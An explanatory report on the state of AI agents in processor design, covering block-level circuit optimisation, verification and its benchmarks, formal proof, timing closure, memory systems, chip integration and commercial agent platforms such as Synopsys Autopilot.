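OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño, a chip with perhaps 100 billion transistors, but the company's own tests of whole-core design used cores with well under a million. The size of the chip is a poor guide to the size of the models' task. A BF16 multiplier has very roughly 1,000 gate equivalents, fewer than QTcore-A1, the 8-bit processor that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. Jalapeño is large because people copied such circuits many times and designed the structure around them.

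In a block project, people have also made most of the difficult decisions in advance. They have divided the chip into blocks and specified what each one receives, what it must produce and when. The model can work on one block without understanding the rest, and the tools give it a clear number to improve. If an edit fails the equivalence check, the team keeps the old circuit and loses only some computing time. An agent that designs a chip from a specification has no earlier circuit to return to, and a poor early decision about the pipeline or the memory can affect everything it does later.

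In the RISC-V tests, by contrast, the models did better from a specification than from existing code, but designing from scratch would probably lose much of that advantage under the restrictions of a production GPU. OpenAI let the models omit features and use much more area, and nothing else had to work with the finished core. A replacement block in an AMD GPU has to fit the space, timing and connections of the chip around it, and it must keep every function that the other blocks or the software rely on.

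Working block by block also limits what a model can fix. It could improve every circuit in a GPU and still leave the caches too small or the cores waiting for data, because those problems come from how the blocks fit together. Still, the method can be useful immediately, even if the model never learns to design a whole chip. OpenAI is now working with Synopsys on GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to run chip-design software, read its reports on timing, area and verification, and propose the next version of a circuit.

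## Why verification limits what agents can build

When a model rewrites a finished circuit, software can compare the new version with the old one. A new processor has no earlier version to compare against, so its designers have to define correct behaviour themselves and then search for cases where the design departs from it. This search grows faster than the design, and agents are still much worse at it than at writing RTL.

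### States and interactions

Each flip-flop stores one bit, so a circuit with n flip-flops has 2^n possible states. QTcore-A1, the 8-bit processor from 2023, has 168 flip-flops and therefore about 4 × 10^50 states. The Tokyo out-of-order core has 10,320 flip-flops, according to Itoh and Kadomoto, and its number of states has more than 3,100 digits.

These numbers overstate the work, because most of the states never occur and many others differ only in the data. The number of possible interactions between features is a better guide. The eight microarchitectural features listed at the start form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Doubling the features to sixteen would give 120 pairs, about four times as many, and 560 groups of three, ten times as many.

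Many combinations of events in a CPU core need their own test. For example, an interrupt, a signal that makes the core pause its program to serve a device, may arrive while a division is half finished and an earlier load is still waiting for memory. An accelerator can grow by repeating a tested unit, which adds few such cases. This is one reason the accelerators agents have built are larger than their CPU cores.

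### How production teams check a chip

Commercial teams combine several verification methods because each one misses some faults. Early on, they mostly simulate the design and compare its behavior with a reference model. Many companies build their testbenches with the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard framework that lets them reuse testbench components.

Engineers cannot think of every awkward case, so they let a program generate random inputs under constraints that keep the inputs legal and make rare events more common. For instance, if the program sends half of all memory accesses to the same few addresses, those accesses collide constantly.

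Random tests leave gaps, so the team sets targets for code and functional coverage and writes more tests for whatever isn't covered. But a test can exercise a line without checking its result, so full coverage doesn't mean the design is correct.

Formal proof covers every possible input, but only for rules someone has written down, and it works best on small blocks. For whole chips, teams use emulators, machines that imitate the design with FPGAs or special processors. They typically run at around a megahertz, fast enough to boot an operating system and test its drivers before the chip exists. When the first chips come back from the factory, engineers run the same software and random programs at full speed, but they can no longer see most of the internal signals.

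Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a chip can pass all the checks before manufacture and still fail. Separately tested parts may rest on assumptions that conflict only when the real hardware, firmware and power supply are combined.

### The industry survey

Siemens, which sells verification software, surveys engineers every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 participants, of whom 320 work on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. Participants report that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. In 2024, 75% of projects were behind schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

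Harry Foster, the survey's lead researcher, writes in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of custom-chip participants reported first-silicon success, compared with 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means the first version from the factory was good enough for production. The other chips needed at least one more version, though the first was not necessarily useless. Siemens put the rate at about 30% over the two decades before 2022, and at 24% in 2022.

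The fall may be smaller than it looks. Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable. The 2026 figure represents only about 16 people. More participants now work on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. But even at the old rate of 30%, most chips failed to reach production on the first attempt.

Foster doesn't think the data support a single cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for new versions, but participants also blame firmware, power, clocking, safety and security. In 2024 the decline was especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had begun to design their own chips, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Such companies don't have large chip teams, so they would presumably be keen to buy a design agent.

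Siemens' *Part 8*, from the 2022 edition, reports that an average project had about one verification engineer for each design engineer at peak staffing, while processor projects often had five. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, verification took about 75% of all engineering time on an average project and over 90% on a processor project with five verification engineers per design engineer. An agent that instantly did all the design work but none of the verification would therefore save about a quarter of the labour on the average project and less than a tenth on the processor project.

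### The cost of a missed bug

Krishna and colleagues put the price of a set of masks for TSMC's 2 nm process at more than $30 million. Fixing a faulty tape-out can cost that much again, though a repair that changes only the wiring needs fewer new masks. The delay may be more expensive. Verkor estimates that a leading-edge project costs $400 million over 18 to 36 months, or $11 million to $22 million a month. Keeping the whole team on for four extra months would add $44 million to $89 million.

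A bug that reaches customers can cost far more. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Its divider took each digit of the result from a lookup table, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, but it eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

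Random testing is a poor way to find a fault that rare. Trying to prove the table correct for every input would have revealed it without running any divisions.

### Simulation speed

The Tokyo core shows how slow simulation is. It ran 8,000 rounds of CoreMark on an FPGA in 10.95 seconds at 130 MHz, which is about 1.42 billion clock cycles. Simulating the same run took 3.91 hours, including the time to build the simulation model:

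1.42 billion cycles ÷ 14,076 seconds ≈ 100,000 cycles per second

At about 100,000 cycles per second, simulating one second of a 4 GHz core's operation would take about 11 hours. A commercial core would take longer, because the simulator has to calculate much more logic in each cycle. Simulating nine billion Pentium divisions at the same rate, with about 40 cycles each, would take around six weeks.

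The FPGA evaluation took 24.5 minutes, nearly all of it spent laying out the design. Once a layout exists, loading it and repeating the run takes less than half a minute. The FPGA was about ten times faster for a new version of the core and about 500 times faster for another run of the same version. An agent that changes the RTL after every test gets only the tenfold speedup.

More servers speed up a set of many short tests, because each test can run on its own machine. They help much less with one long run, because every cycle depends on the one before. Itoh and Kadomoto ran their simulation on a single processor thread. Long runs matter because some faults take time to develop. The load-predictor slowdown in the Tokyo core appeared after around 40 million cycles, which is only about seven minutes of simulation, but the short test had stopped long before then. A more capable model may choose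 better tests, but they can still run only as fast as the simulator allows. The simulator also limited Verkor's tests of VerTQ.

### The reference-model argument

Agents have done best when they could check a design against a trusted reference. VerCore had the Spike simulator, the Tokyo core had a Python model of its instruction set, and OpenAI's models had the original circuits in Jalapeño and AMD's chips. Krishna and colleagues' encryption core had a standard cryptography library, which the agent used to check results on the official test cases and about 100,000 random ones. With such a reference, an agent can find a mistake even if it has misread part of the specification.

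Agents are therefore likely to struggle with behaviour that no such model covers. Memory ordering is one example. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One core writes 1 to x and then 1 to y, while another core reads y and then x. If the second core gets 1 for y and 0 for x, the writes seem to have happened in the wrong order. RISC-V allows this result because cores may reorder accesses to different addresses. But if both reads go to the same address, the second must not return an older value than the first.

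A simple reference model that runs one instruction at a time produces only one of the permitted results. The chip's result may therefore differ from the model's and still be correct, so the checker needs the whole set of permitted results. Cache coherence raises the same difficulty, because caches should be invisible to programs and an instruction-set model normally leaves them out.

Interrupts add a timing problem because they can arrive in any clock cycle, while the model works in whole instructions and cannot predict where the core will stop. The testbench usually gives the model the point where the core took the interrupt and compares what happens afterwards, so a separate test must check whether the core responded soon enough. The model captures even less of power states, because it does not represent a unit losing its register contents when it is switched off.

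VerCore and the Tokyo core are evidence that agents succeed with a reference model, but not that agents fail without one. Both are single-core designs without caches, so their agents never had to handle cache coherence. Frostbite's agents had no equivalent of Spike and wrote their own model. This makes Frostbite a partial counterexample to the claim that agents fail without a reference model, though no one outside the project has tested the result yet.

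The load-predictor fault also complicates the argument. It affected only the Tokyo core's speed, and the Python model could not reveal it, so the agents relied on cycle counts from an earlier version. They needed a measurement they could trust, but it did not have to come from a reference model.

A more direct test comes from Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, who took on memory ordering itself. They proved that their processor follows a formal version of RISC-V's rules for any program and any number of cores. The proof goes through an imaginary core that runs one instruction at a time, in order:

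1. Whatever the real out-of-order core does, the imaginary core could also have done.
2. Any number of imaginary cores that share a memory obey the RISC-V rules.

The first step deals only with out-of-order execution inside a single core, and the second deals only with the traffic between cores. Language-model agents wrote most of the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. The two researchers wrote the initial specifications, the hardware and the invariants (conditions that hold at every moment).

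Lee and Kang's processor has no caches, register renaming or multiple issue, so it is still far from a commercial one. But the result suggests that agents can work on memory ordering once someone has defined it exactly. The argument seems right in a narrower form: agents need a precise definition of correct behavior, and people still have to write most of it for the hardest parts of a processor.

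### Verification benchmarks

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced CVDP, NVIDIA's main benchmark for hardware tasks, which has 783 problems. In that paper, language models did much worse at writing testbenches and assertions (rules that the simulator or a proof program checks) than at writing other code.

Agents have since nearly solved CVDP's tasks on writing and repairing RTL. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) passed 89 of 92 tasks in one group, 286 of 302 in another and 73 of 75 in a third. But none of these groups includes CVDP's 187 problems on testbenches and assertions, which require a commercial simulator. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), a similar project, left them out for that reason. High CVDP scores in 2026 are therefore mostly evidence of how well agents design hardware rather than how well they verify it.

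Some designs that pass the tests are also wrong. Wang and colleagues rechecked their 448 passing designs by rerunning the official tests with different random inputs and using reference designs where they had them. They found faults in 31, or 7%. The true share is probably higher, because they had references for only 216 of the designs.

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, tested verification itself. In each of 95 tasks, an agent receives a specification and a list of the design's connections, but not its RTL. It has to list the features, plan the tests and write a complete UVM testbench with its own reference model. The evaluation then runs the testbench on the correct design and on ten copies, each with one planted bug. The best of 13 combinations was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's Codex agent:

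| Requirement | Tasks passed, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 |
| It accepts the correct design | 90 |
| The agent's reference model makes no errors | 67 |
| It catches all ten planted bugs | 53 |
| It reaches 90% on all four coverage measures | 35 |
| All of these | 20 |

Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code completed 16 tasks. In the Codex results, ten of the 35 testbenches that met every coverage target still missed at least one bug. Of the 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 had a reference model that gave wrong answers on inputs the agent had not chosen. One misunderstanding can end up in both the RTL and the tests, as with Redwood.

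Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures from an earlier run and attributed 35 of them to insufficient testing. In one, a network filter should have accepted only packets with the hexadecimal type code 0800. The agent tried other codes, but none that differed from 0800 only in the last bit, so it missed a bug that made the filter ignore that bit. In another, the testbench held its data steady until a write had finished, so a circuit that read the data too late gave the same results as one that stored it at the right moment. More tests of the same kind would not have caught either bug.

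The score of 20 out of 95 probably understates what agents could do in a company. These agents could not read the RTL or see their coverage figures as they worked, as engineers normally can, and they spent only about 16 minutes on each task. The coverage targets were achievable, since human experts had met them on every design. But the designs are single blocks or small subsystems of at most about 23,000 lines, far simpler than a commercial processor.

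### Formal proof

Bounded proofs are the easiest formal proofs to automate. Software checks a rule for every legal input over a fixed number of clock cycles. Wang and colleagues used this method on a small encryption accelerator that had passed its official tests. After finishing a job, the circuit waited for its start signal to drop before it became ready again. If a new one-cycle start pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it. The official tests always left a gap between jobs, so they never triggered the fault. The proof software found a 12-step sequence that did, and an eight-line change fixed the fault.

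A bounded proof doesn't cover the cycles after its bound. To cover every cycle, engineers normally use induction, which has the same two steps as sequential equivalence checking. The step from one cycle to the next often fails even when the rule is true. Take a 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 each cycle, with the rule that it never equals 7. A counter at 5 obeys the rule but breaks it one cycle later. The real counter never reaches 5, but the proof software doesn't rule that state out.

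The remedy is to add a helper assertion, here that the counter is always even. An even number plus 2 is even, and 7 is odd, so the proof now succeeds immediately. In a real design, the helpers may describe how several queues and counters relate. *Rtl2lean* (2026) cites the need for such design-specific intermediate results as one reason proofs about RTL take so much work. Language models are well suited to guessing helpers because the proof software rejects any that are false. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) uses agents to write them.

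### Checking as work for agents

An agent measuring the speed and power of standard cells can get the right answers from a circuit simulator, but the hard parts of processor verification have no equivalent. Some engineers still consider verification ideal work for agents, since much of it consists of running tools, reading reports and trying again. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) makes this case with an example in which an engineer tells an agent to measure a library of standard cells and fix any problems without asking questions while the engineer sleeps. Siemens says this reduces a job of several weeks to days.

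ChipArc's agents tried to make an encryption accelerator smaller and faster. A control program accepted a change only if it passed every functional and formal check and improved the measured results. The work took 1,492 evaluations and cost $55. Few companies would pay engineers to test so many variants of one small block. The final circuit took up 68% less area than the agents' unoptimised first version.

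Repetition could also improve the tests themselves. In DVBench, the best combination caught 86% of the planted bugs on average. At that rate, about three of 20 similar bugs in a block would go undetected. If a second agent wrote its own testbench and its misses were unrelated to the first agent's, the expected number left would fall below one. But their misses are probably related, because models trained on similar material tend to overlook similar cases. A real project also has no list of planted bugs for checking which testbench is complete.

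Companies already use AI for parts of verification. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI, including older machine-learning methods as well as language models, beyond trials. They use it most often for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. Only 9.0% describe AI as broadly integrated across their verification work, and trust is among the main obstacles. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists verification agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main vendors of chip-design software. It stresses that the tool or engineer receiving an agent's output has to decide whether to accept it.

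In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) argues that agents have turned machine-checked proof from an expensive extra into a way to save labour. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a group of agents for five weeks, mostly in evenings and at weekends. They wrote a compiler, a small operating program and a chip with a RISC-V core, which Hickey submitted to Tiny Tapeout in August 2026. Lean checked the proofs, and no person reviewed them or wrote any RTL. The project logged about 250 mistakes during two weeks of the mathematical work, but Lean accepted no incorrect proofs.

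Hickey still had to specify what the system should do and read what each theorem stated. The proofs also covered only part of the chip. Of the 902 flip-flops in the August design, 288 came from sources that Lean had checked. These are in multiply-and-add units and the circuits that feed them data. The other 614, apparently including those in the RISC-V core, came from RTL that agents wrote in the ordinary way.

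## Timing closure, memory systems and integration

A processor can pass every functional test and still be unfit for sale. Its signals may arrive too late for the clock, its cores may spend most of their time waiting for data, or its connections to other chips may not work. AI agents have solved timing problems in small cores, but under easier conditions than manufacturing requires. They have built very little of a commercial memory system, and most of what surrounds a core has come from people or ready-made boards.

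### The setup condition

At each tick of the clock, or clock edge, a register puts out a new value, which travels through logic gates to the next register. The value has to arrive shortly before the following edge, so the clock period has a lower limit:

clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + setup time + skew

The register delay is the time the sending register takes to output its value. The setup time is how long the receiving register needs a steady input before the clock edge. Skew allows for the clock edge reaching the receiving register earlier than the sending one.

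At 1.48 GHz, VerCore's clock period is 676 picoseconds. If the register delay is 40 picoseconds, the setup time 15 and the skew 20, 601 picoseconds remain for logic. If a gate and its wire take 20 picoseconds on average, a signal can pass through 30 gates in a row. A fast 32-bit adder needs about a dozen, and forwarding or a branch decision adds more.

Timing software adds up these delays along each path and reports a setup violation wherever the total is too long. Designers can often fix a violation with stronger gates or shorter wires. Otherwise they have to change the RTL and test it again. Krishna and colleagues consider a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of human chip design, because it undoes finished work and may introduce new bugs.

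Data can also arrive too early and overwrite a value before the next register has safely stored it. The condition for avoiding this doesn't contain the clock period:

register delay + shortest logic delay ≥ hold time + skew

If two registers have no logic between them, a register delay of 40 picoseconds and a hold time of 10 picoseconds, the path tolerates 30 picoseconds of clock skew before a hold violation occurs. A hold violation can make a chip fail at any clock speed, whereas a chip with a setup violation may still work at a slower one.

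### Timing in a production chip

The example uses one delay for each gate, but real delays vary with differences in how the transistors were manufactured, the supply voltage and the temperature. Heat usually slows a gate, but at low voltage cold can slow it more. Engineers therefore check both. Three transistor speeds, three voltages, two temperatures and five assumptions about the wires make 90 combinations. Separate settings for normal operation, testing and low power raise the number to 270.

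Design teams skip combinations of conditions that other combinations already cover, but a single layout has to pass all the rest. A change that fixes a setup violation in slow conditions can cause a hold violation in fast ones. If slow conditions made all of VerCore's delays 30% longer, its clock period would be 879 picoseconds and its clock speed 1.14 GHz.

The supply voltage also drops on its way to the gates. At about 1 volt, AMD's 600 W Venice processor would draw 600 amperes. A resistance of just 0.1 milliohms in the supply would lower the voltage by 0.06 volts, or 6%, and slow the gates by roughly the same proportion. The drop is worst where many circuits switch at once, such as when an idle arithmetic unit starts working, so it depends on the program as well as the layout.

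Neighbouring wires also disturb each other, an effect known as crosstalk. Suppose half of a wire's capacitance is to its neighbours. If they switch in the opposite direction at the same moment, that half counts double, and the gate driving the wire must charge 1.5 times the usual capacitance. If they switch in the same direction at the same moment, the gate must charge only half the usual capacitance. Crosstalk can therefore make a signal arrive too late or too early.

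Distance adds to these problems in a large chip. VerCore's layout is a square 70 micrometres wide. The largest ordinary die is 33 mm long, about 470 times that width, and a signal needs several clock cycles to cross it. Different teams lay out different blocks and have to agree on how much of each cycle a signal may spend in each block. If a signal takes longer than its share in one block, another block may have to change.

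Verkor's request split each clock cycle evenly between VerCore and its missing caches, giving each 338 picoseconds. AMD's Zen 5 takes four cycles, or 800 picoseconds at 5 GHz, to calculate an address and load a value from its 48 KB data cache. If a real cache took 500 picoseconds to respond, VerCore's clock period would grow to 838 picoseconds and its clock speed would fall to 1.19 GHz, unless the agent gave the cache an extra pipeline stage.

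FPGA makers do much of this work for their customers. The Tokyo core met its clock period with only 3 picoseconds to spare, which is acceptable on an FPGA because the maker's timing software already allows for slow chips and low voltage. A team that makes its own chip has to set those margins itself.

### What an ASAP7 result shows

A clock speed on ASAP7, a free process kit that imitates a 7 nm process, is evidence that an agent can find slow paths in a timing report, fix them and lay out the wiring under realistic design rules. It also lets readers compare designs such as VerCore and Hsu's similar core, provided both projects assumed the same transistor speed.

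The absolute figure of 1.48 GHz is much less reliable. Krishna and colleagues give this one clock speed for VerCore without specifying the transistor speed, voltage or temperature it assumes. They also don't mention checks for crosstalk or supply-voltage drop. Because no factory makes ASAP7 chips, nobody can measure how far off the kit's predictions are, or what share of a batch would reach that speed. The kit's placeholder memories can't be used to estimate the speed of a real cache, which often lies on a commercial core's slowest path.

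Using a foundry's process design kit would remove some of these doubts, but the task would still be small. VerCore has no long wires, no separately designed blocks and only one clock, so even a perfect result on a core of this size would be weak evidence that an agent could close timing on a flagship die.

### Agents at physical design

In *AI Agents for Automatic Chip Design from Specification to GDS*, a student project at Arizona State University, Rauniyar connected a ChatGPT-based agent to the free OpenROAD scripts and tested it on five small circuits. The agent completed a sequence detector, a dot product and an exponential function, but a 16-bit multiplier ended with 15 setup violations and a digital filter with 29.

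Multipliers and filters add many numbers together, which creates long chains of logic unless the designer divides them into stages. VerCore's agent used the same layout scripts and built a multiplier that easily met its clock target, so the tools can't be the cause of the difference. It could come from a better model, more attempts or more precise instructions.

Timing results also depend on the constraints file, which specifies how fast each clock runs and which paths the software should ignore. A false path exists in the circuit, but no signal needs to cross it in a single cycle. If an agent marks a real path as false, the software skips it, and the chip may fail despite a clean report.

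LLM4SDC, one of the 115 systems in the survey by Liu and colleagues, writes timing constraint files from a specification and the design. Its output is almost always valid code and scores 0.93 for expressing the intended meaning, but its accuracy on false paths is only 0.67. Its constraints also improved timing margins by 29.4%, though this is a doubtful measure of quality because wrongly ignoring a slow path would also improve the reported margin.

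Agents do better when they can change a setting and measure the result numerically. ORFS-Agent, another system in the survey, adjusts the options of the OpenROAD scripts. It improved wire length or clock period by more than 13% on average over a conventional tuning program, using 600 trial runs instead of 1,000.

Repairing the layout itself is harder. drcAgent combines a vision-language model with Calibre, a commercial program that checks design rules. It fixed 76% of violations in the easiest of three rule groups, 60% in the middle one and 25% in the hardest. In a separate study that Liu and colleagues cite, agents did well on small, regular cases but much worse as the designs grew and the rules began to interact. A large chip cannot go to the factory with even a few serious violations, so a 25% repair rate would leave engineers to fix most of the hardest ones themselves.

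The best result at a modern node comes from very small layouts. An agent by Ho and Ren redesigned 17 complex storage cells in a 2 nm technology, and all passed DRC and LVS. The best was 19.4% smaller than before. Cells like these repeat many times across a chip, so the saving could be valuable, but placing and wiring millions of them is a different task.

### Cache controllers and address translation

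A memory system has to supply data quickly while hiding their location from the program. For example, a 32 KB cache with 64-byte lines and eight possible places for each line has 64 sets of eight places. Six bits of the address select a byte within the line, the next six select the set, and the cache compares the remaining bits with the labels of the eight lines stored there.

If one label matches, the cache returns the data. If none does, the controller has to choose a line to remove, write it back to memory if the core has changed it, request the new line, and record which instruction is waiting. A good controller accepts further requests in the meantime. If one of these is for the line it has just removed, and the changed data are still on their way to memory, the new read could reach memory before they do and return an old value. The controller therefore has to check its outgoing queue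 before reading from memory.

With virtual memory, the core must translate the address for each access. When pages are 4 KB, the usual smallest size, translation leaves the lowest 12 bits of an address unchanged. The 32 KB cache uses all 12 to select its set and byte, so it can start the lookup while the core translates the remaining bits. A cache with twice as many sets would need a thirteenth bit and could not start the lookup early as simply. Zen 5's 48 KB cache keeps the same 64 sets but holds 12 lines in each.

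The stored translations can also become out of date. When the operating system moves a page, every core that might hold the old translation has to discard it before another program uses that memory. The operating system and the hardware have to coordinate this while the other cores keep running.

### A coherence race between two cores

In a basic coherence protocol, several caches may hold a line for reading, but only one may hold it for writing. A circuit called the directory tracks the copies and handles requests for each line one at a time. Suppose cores A and B each have a readable copy of a line that contains two variables, x and y, both 0. A is about to set x to 1, and B is about to set y to 1.

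1. Both cores ask the directory for permission to write. Neither asks for the data, because each already has a copy.
2. The directory handles A's request first. It tells B to discard its copy, and A sets x to 1.
3. The directory reaches B's request. If it grants permission without sending new data, and B writes to its old copy, B's line contains x = 0 and y = 1. A's change has disappeared.

The correct result is x = 1 and y = 1. To get it, the directory must detect that B no longer has a valid copy, fetch the changed line from A and send it to B along with the write permission. B's cache needs a temporary state to record that it lost its data while waiting to write. In a textbook protocol with three basic states (modified, shared and invalid), each cache also has about eight temporary states like this one.

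The fault appears only when the two requests overlap. It can occur even if the programs share no variables, because x and y happen to be in the same cache line. In a processor with several dies, such as Venice, messages also take different amounts of time to arrive.

### DRAM and HBM interfaces

Data that isn't in any cache has to come from DRAM, which is organised in rows. The memory controller opens a row, reads from it and closes it before opening another in the same bank. Each of these steps takes roughly 14 nanoseconds, so a read takes about 14 nanoseconds if its row is already open and about 42 if it has to replace another row. The controller reorders requests to use open rows, but it must not keep any request waiting forever.

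A typical DDR5 DRAM chip also needs a refresh every 3.9 microseconds, and each refresh takes about 0.3 microseconds. A simple controller would lose almost 8% of the time to refreshes, so better controllers refresh some banks while others serve requests.

The electrical connection is harder still. At Venice's 12.8 billion transfers per second, each bit lasts 78 picoseconds, about a ninth of VerCore's clock period. Because the data lines differ slightly in length and strength, the interface sends test patterns at start-up and adjusts each line's delay and voltage threshold. It may need to repeat this as the chip warms up. HBM4 runs each line more slowly, but its many thousands of lines are too fine for an ordinary circuit board.

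### What agent-designed chips use for memory

| Chip | Memory in the published tests | What the agents did not have to build |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Simulated caches that answer within the cycle | Caches, address translation, DRAM control |
| Tokyo core | 96 KB inside the FPGA | Caches, address translation, DRAM control |
| VerTQ | Simulated memory | A memory controller |
| Redwood | 512 KB in each tile, plus external memory over a standard bus | A memory controller, coherence between tiles |
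| Frostbite | Memories beside the tiles and a third-level cache | Most of the coherence hardware |

The omissions suit the purposes of Redwood, where software controls data placement as it does in Jalapeño, and of Frostbite, whose programs cannot change shared data. VerCore and the Tokyo core, however, are conventional CPUs that would need caches to run large programs anywhere near their published speeds.

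An agent that can build an out-of-order core can probably build a simple cache, since textbooks and open designs explain caches in detail. It is less certain that it could implement cache coherence. The nearest evidence in the survey is Stitch, a system that repairs circuits for communication between blocks on a chip. In a test of 100 protocol violations across 11 designs, Stitch repaired 19% on the first attempt and 61% within five attempts. Stitch started with the violated rule and the example that broke it, whereas the designer of a new protocol has to find both.

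### Putting the parts together

A commercial chip combines blocks from many teams and suppliers. A memory interface from an outside company typically comes with a fixed shape, many settings and its own clock and power requirements. It has to sit near the edge of the die, where the connections leave the chip. Because the supplier designs the interface's analogue parts for one factory process, a chip company that changes factories usually needs a different version. Large companies also buy such blocks. The news list on Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* includes a multi-year IP agreement between Amazon and Synopsys for Amazon's own chips.

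Blocks often run on unrelated clocks. If a signal changes just as the receiving register samples it, the register can hover briefly between 0 and 1. Designers pass signals that cross between clocks through two or more registers in a row to let them settle. Ordinary RTL simulation doesn't reproduce the hovering, so a design that lacks one of these registers can pass every test. Verkor avoided the problem by asking for all of VerCore's connections to use one clock.

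High-speed links depend on voltages and the exact shapes of transistors and wires. On one of the MI455X's 200-gigabit links, each signal level lasts about 10 picoseconds if it encodes two bits, as is common at this speed. Agents have worked on much simpler analogue circuits. MenTeR solved 84.2% of 24 small design tasks at the first attempt, as measured in circuit simulation. LayoutCopilot turns a designer's requests into changes to an analogue layout, but the designer decides whether to accept them because design rules don't capture everything that matters in such a circuit.

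Test logic affects the whole design because designers put a small switch in front of each register to connect the registers into test chains. If the switch adds 15 picoseconds, it uses 2.5% of the 601 picoseconds available for logic in the VerCore example. The chains also have very short paths between registers, which makes hold violations likely. VerCore's specified connections are a clock, a reset and the two caches, so it has no port for testing a manufactured chip.

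The package has to carry hundreds of amperes in and hundreds of watts of heat out, and its wiring limits where each block's connections can go, so engineers plan the package and the dies together. The chip also needs firmware to adjust the DRAM interface. This firmware has to run before the DRAM works, so it must fit in on-chip memory. If part of it is in read-only memory, a mistake in that part may require new masks.

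### Hand-overs between tools

Each step of the design passes several files to the next, and those files have to match. Liu and colleagues give the example of a layout program that receives a correct netlist with an outdated constraints file or the wrong version of the cell library. The program may stop, produce a layout that misses timing, or give a result that nobody can reproduce.

Suppose an agent splits a slow path by adding a register, but an old constraint still gives that path two clock cycles. The layout software may then allow twice the correct time for each half. The RTL passes its tests and the timing report is clean, but the chip fails at full speed. Liu and colleagues therefore count a clean report as evidence only if version records show that it applies to the exact files handed over.

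Researchers have worked less on these transitions than on writing code. Of the 115 systems in the survey, 63 start from text written for people, mostly to produce RTL or tests, and only 16 mainly take a finished design file from one stage to the next. This is changing, as the number of new systems that produce layouts rose from two in 2024 to seven in the first eight months of 2026.

### Synopsys Autopilot

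Synopsys is developing agents for much of this neglected work. In September 2025, it had only a first prototype of AgentEngineer (Synopsys, 2025). The following July, it demonstrated long-running agents for chip design, including one that sets up and evaluates simulations of how electronic devices cool (Synopsys, 2026). A day later, it announced two workflows that AMD was already using (Synopsys, 2026). In early results, one that finds and fixes faults cut cycle time by up to 40%.

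Synopsys brought these agents together in September 2026 on a platform called Autopilot. According to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, a repost of the announcement, long-running agents plan a job and hand parts of it to specialised agents, which can improve power, performance and area, assemble several dies, draw analogue layouts, prepare masks and start up software on a new chip. The agents share a memory and use Synopsys's own timing and simulation programs, which should reduce the risk of mismatched files. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that there are seven agents and that Synopsys plans general availability by the end of the year.

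Synopsys claims up to 50 times faster verification, 20% higher coverage and a 30% increase in productivity. It doesn't explain how customers measured these gains, and the figures may come from different projects. A 30% increase in productivity would shorten a year's work to a little over nine months, which is useful but far less than a 50-fold speedup. Synopsys doesn't mention a complete chip designed by the agents in the announcement.

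### Ability or access

Agent-designed chips lack much of what a commercial processor contains. This may be because agents cannot do the work yet, or because the groups testing them lack foundry PDKs, commercial tools, licensed blocks and money for masks.

Limited access to fabrication clearly explains some of the gap. Verkor and Hsu laid out their cores with ASAP7, a kit that no factory uses, and masks for a modern process are expensive. Small AI-written chips do get made when fabrication is cheap, as QTcore-C1 was. ChatCPU was also taped out in SkyWater's open 130 nm process. Hsu's agent moved its core from that process to ASAP7 without changing the RTL, so moving it again to a factory's 7 nm kit would probably not be very hard. To reach modern silicon, cores like these mainly need permission to use a factory's kit and money for fabrication.

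Designing a high-speed link properly also requires a factory's transistor data. Researchers can sometimes get this kind of access. Systems in the survey used a commercial 90 nm kit, TSMC's 28 nm process, 12 nm and 40 nm process data and, in Ho and Ren's work, a 2 nm technology. The agents in these projects still worked on single circuits, small blocks or statistical estimates, not complete processors.

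Other results point to limits in the agents' ability. drcAgent had a commercial checker but repaired only a quarter of the hardest violations. Rauniyar's agent failed on two small circuits even though it had every tool it needed. Better access to tools would not have helped either agent, but these results are for particular systems, and newer models might do considerably better.

OpenAI and AMD had nearly everything that academic groups lack. In Jalapeño, people kept control of the memory, links and layout, but the models dated from early 2025. The work on AMD's processors is more recent and used commercial tools, yet the models again improved only individual blocks. This suggests that access to these resources isn't enough on its own. It doesn't prove that the models would have failed at more, because a company has little reason to risk a flagship product to test them.

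Of the gaps, the missing memory systems are the hardest to explain by lack of access. Writing a cache controller, address translation or a coherence protocol in RTL doesn't require a foundry's design kit or masks. Free simulators can run the result, and the open core NaxRiscv already has caches and virtual memory. It is therefore plausible that AI agents can't yet design these systems, but nobody has published a serious attempt that failed. In VerCore's case, the immediate reason is that Verkor told its agent to leave the caches outside the core.

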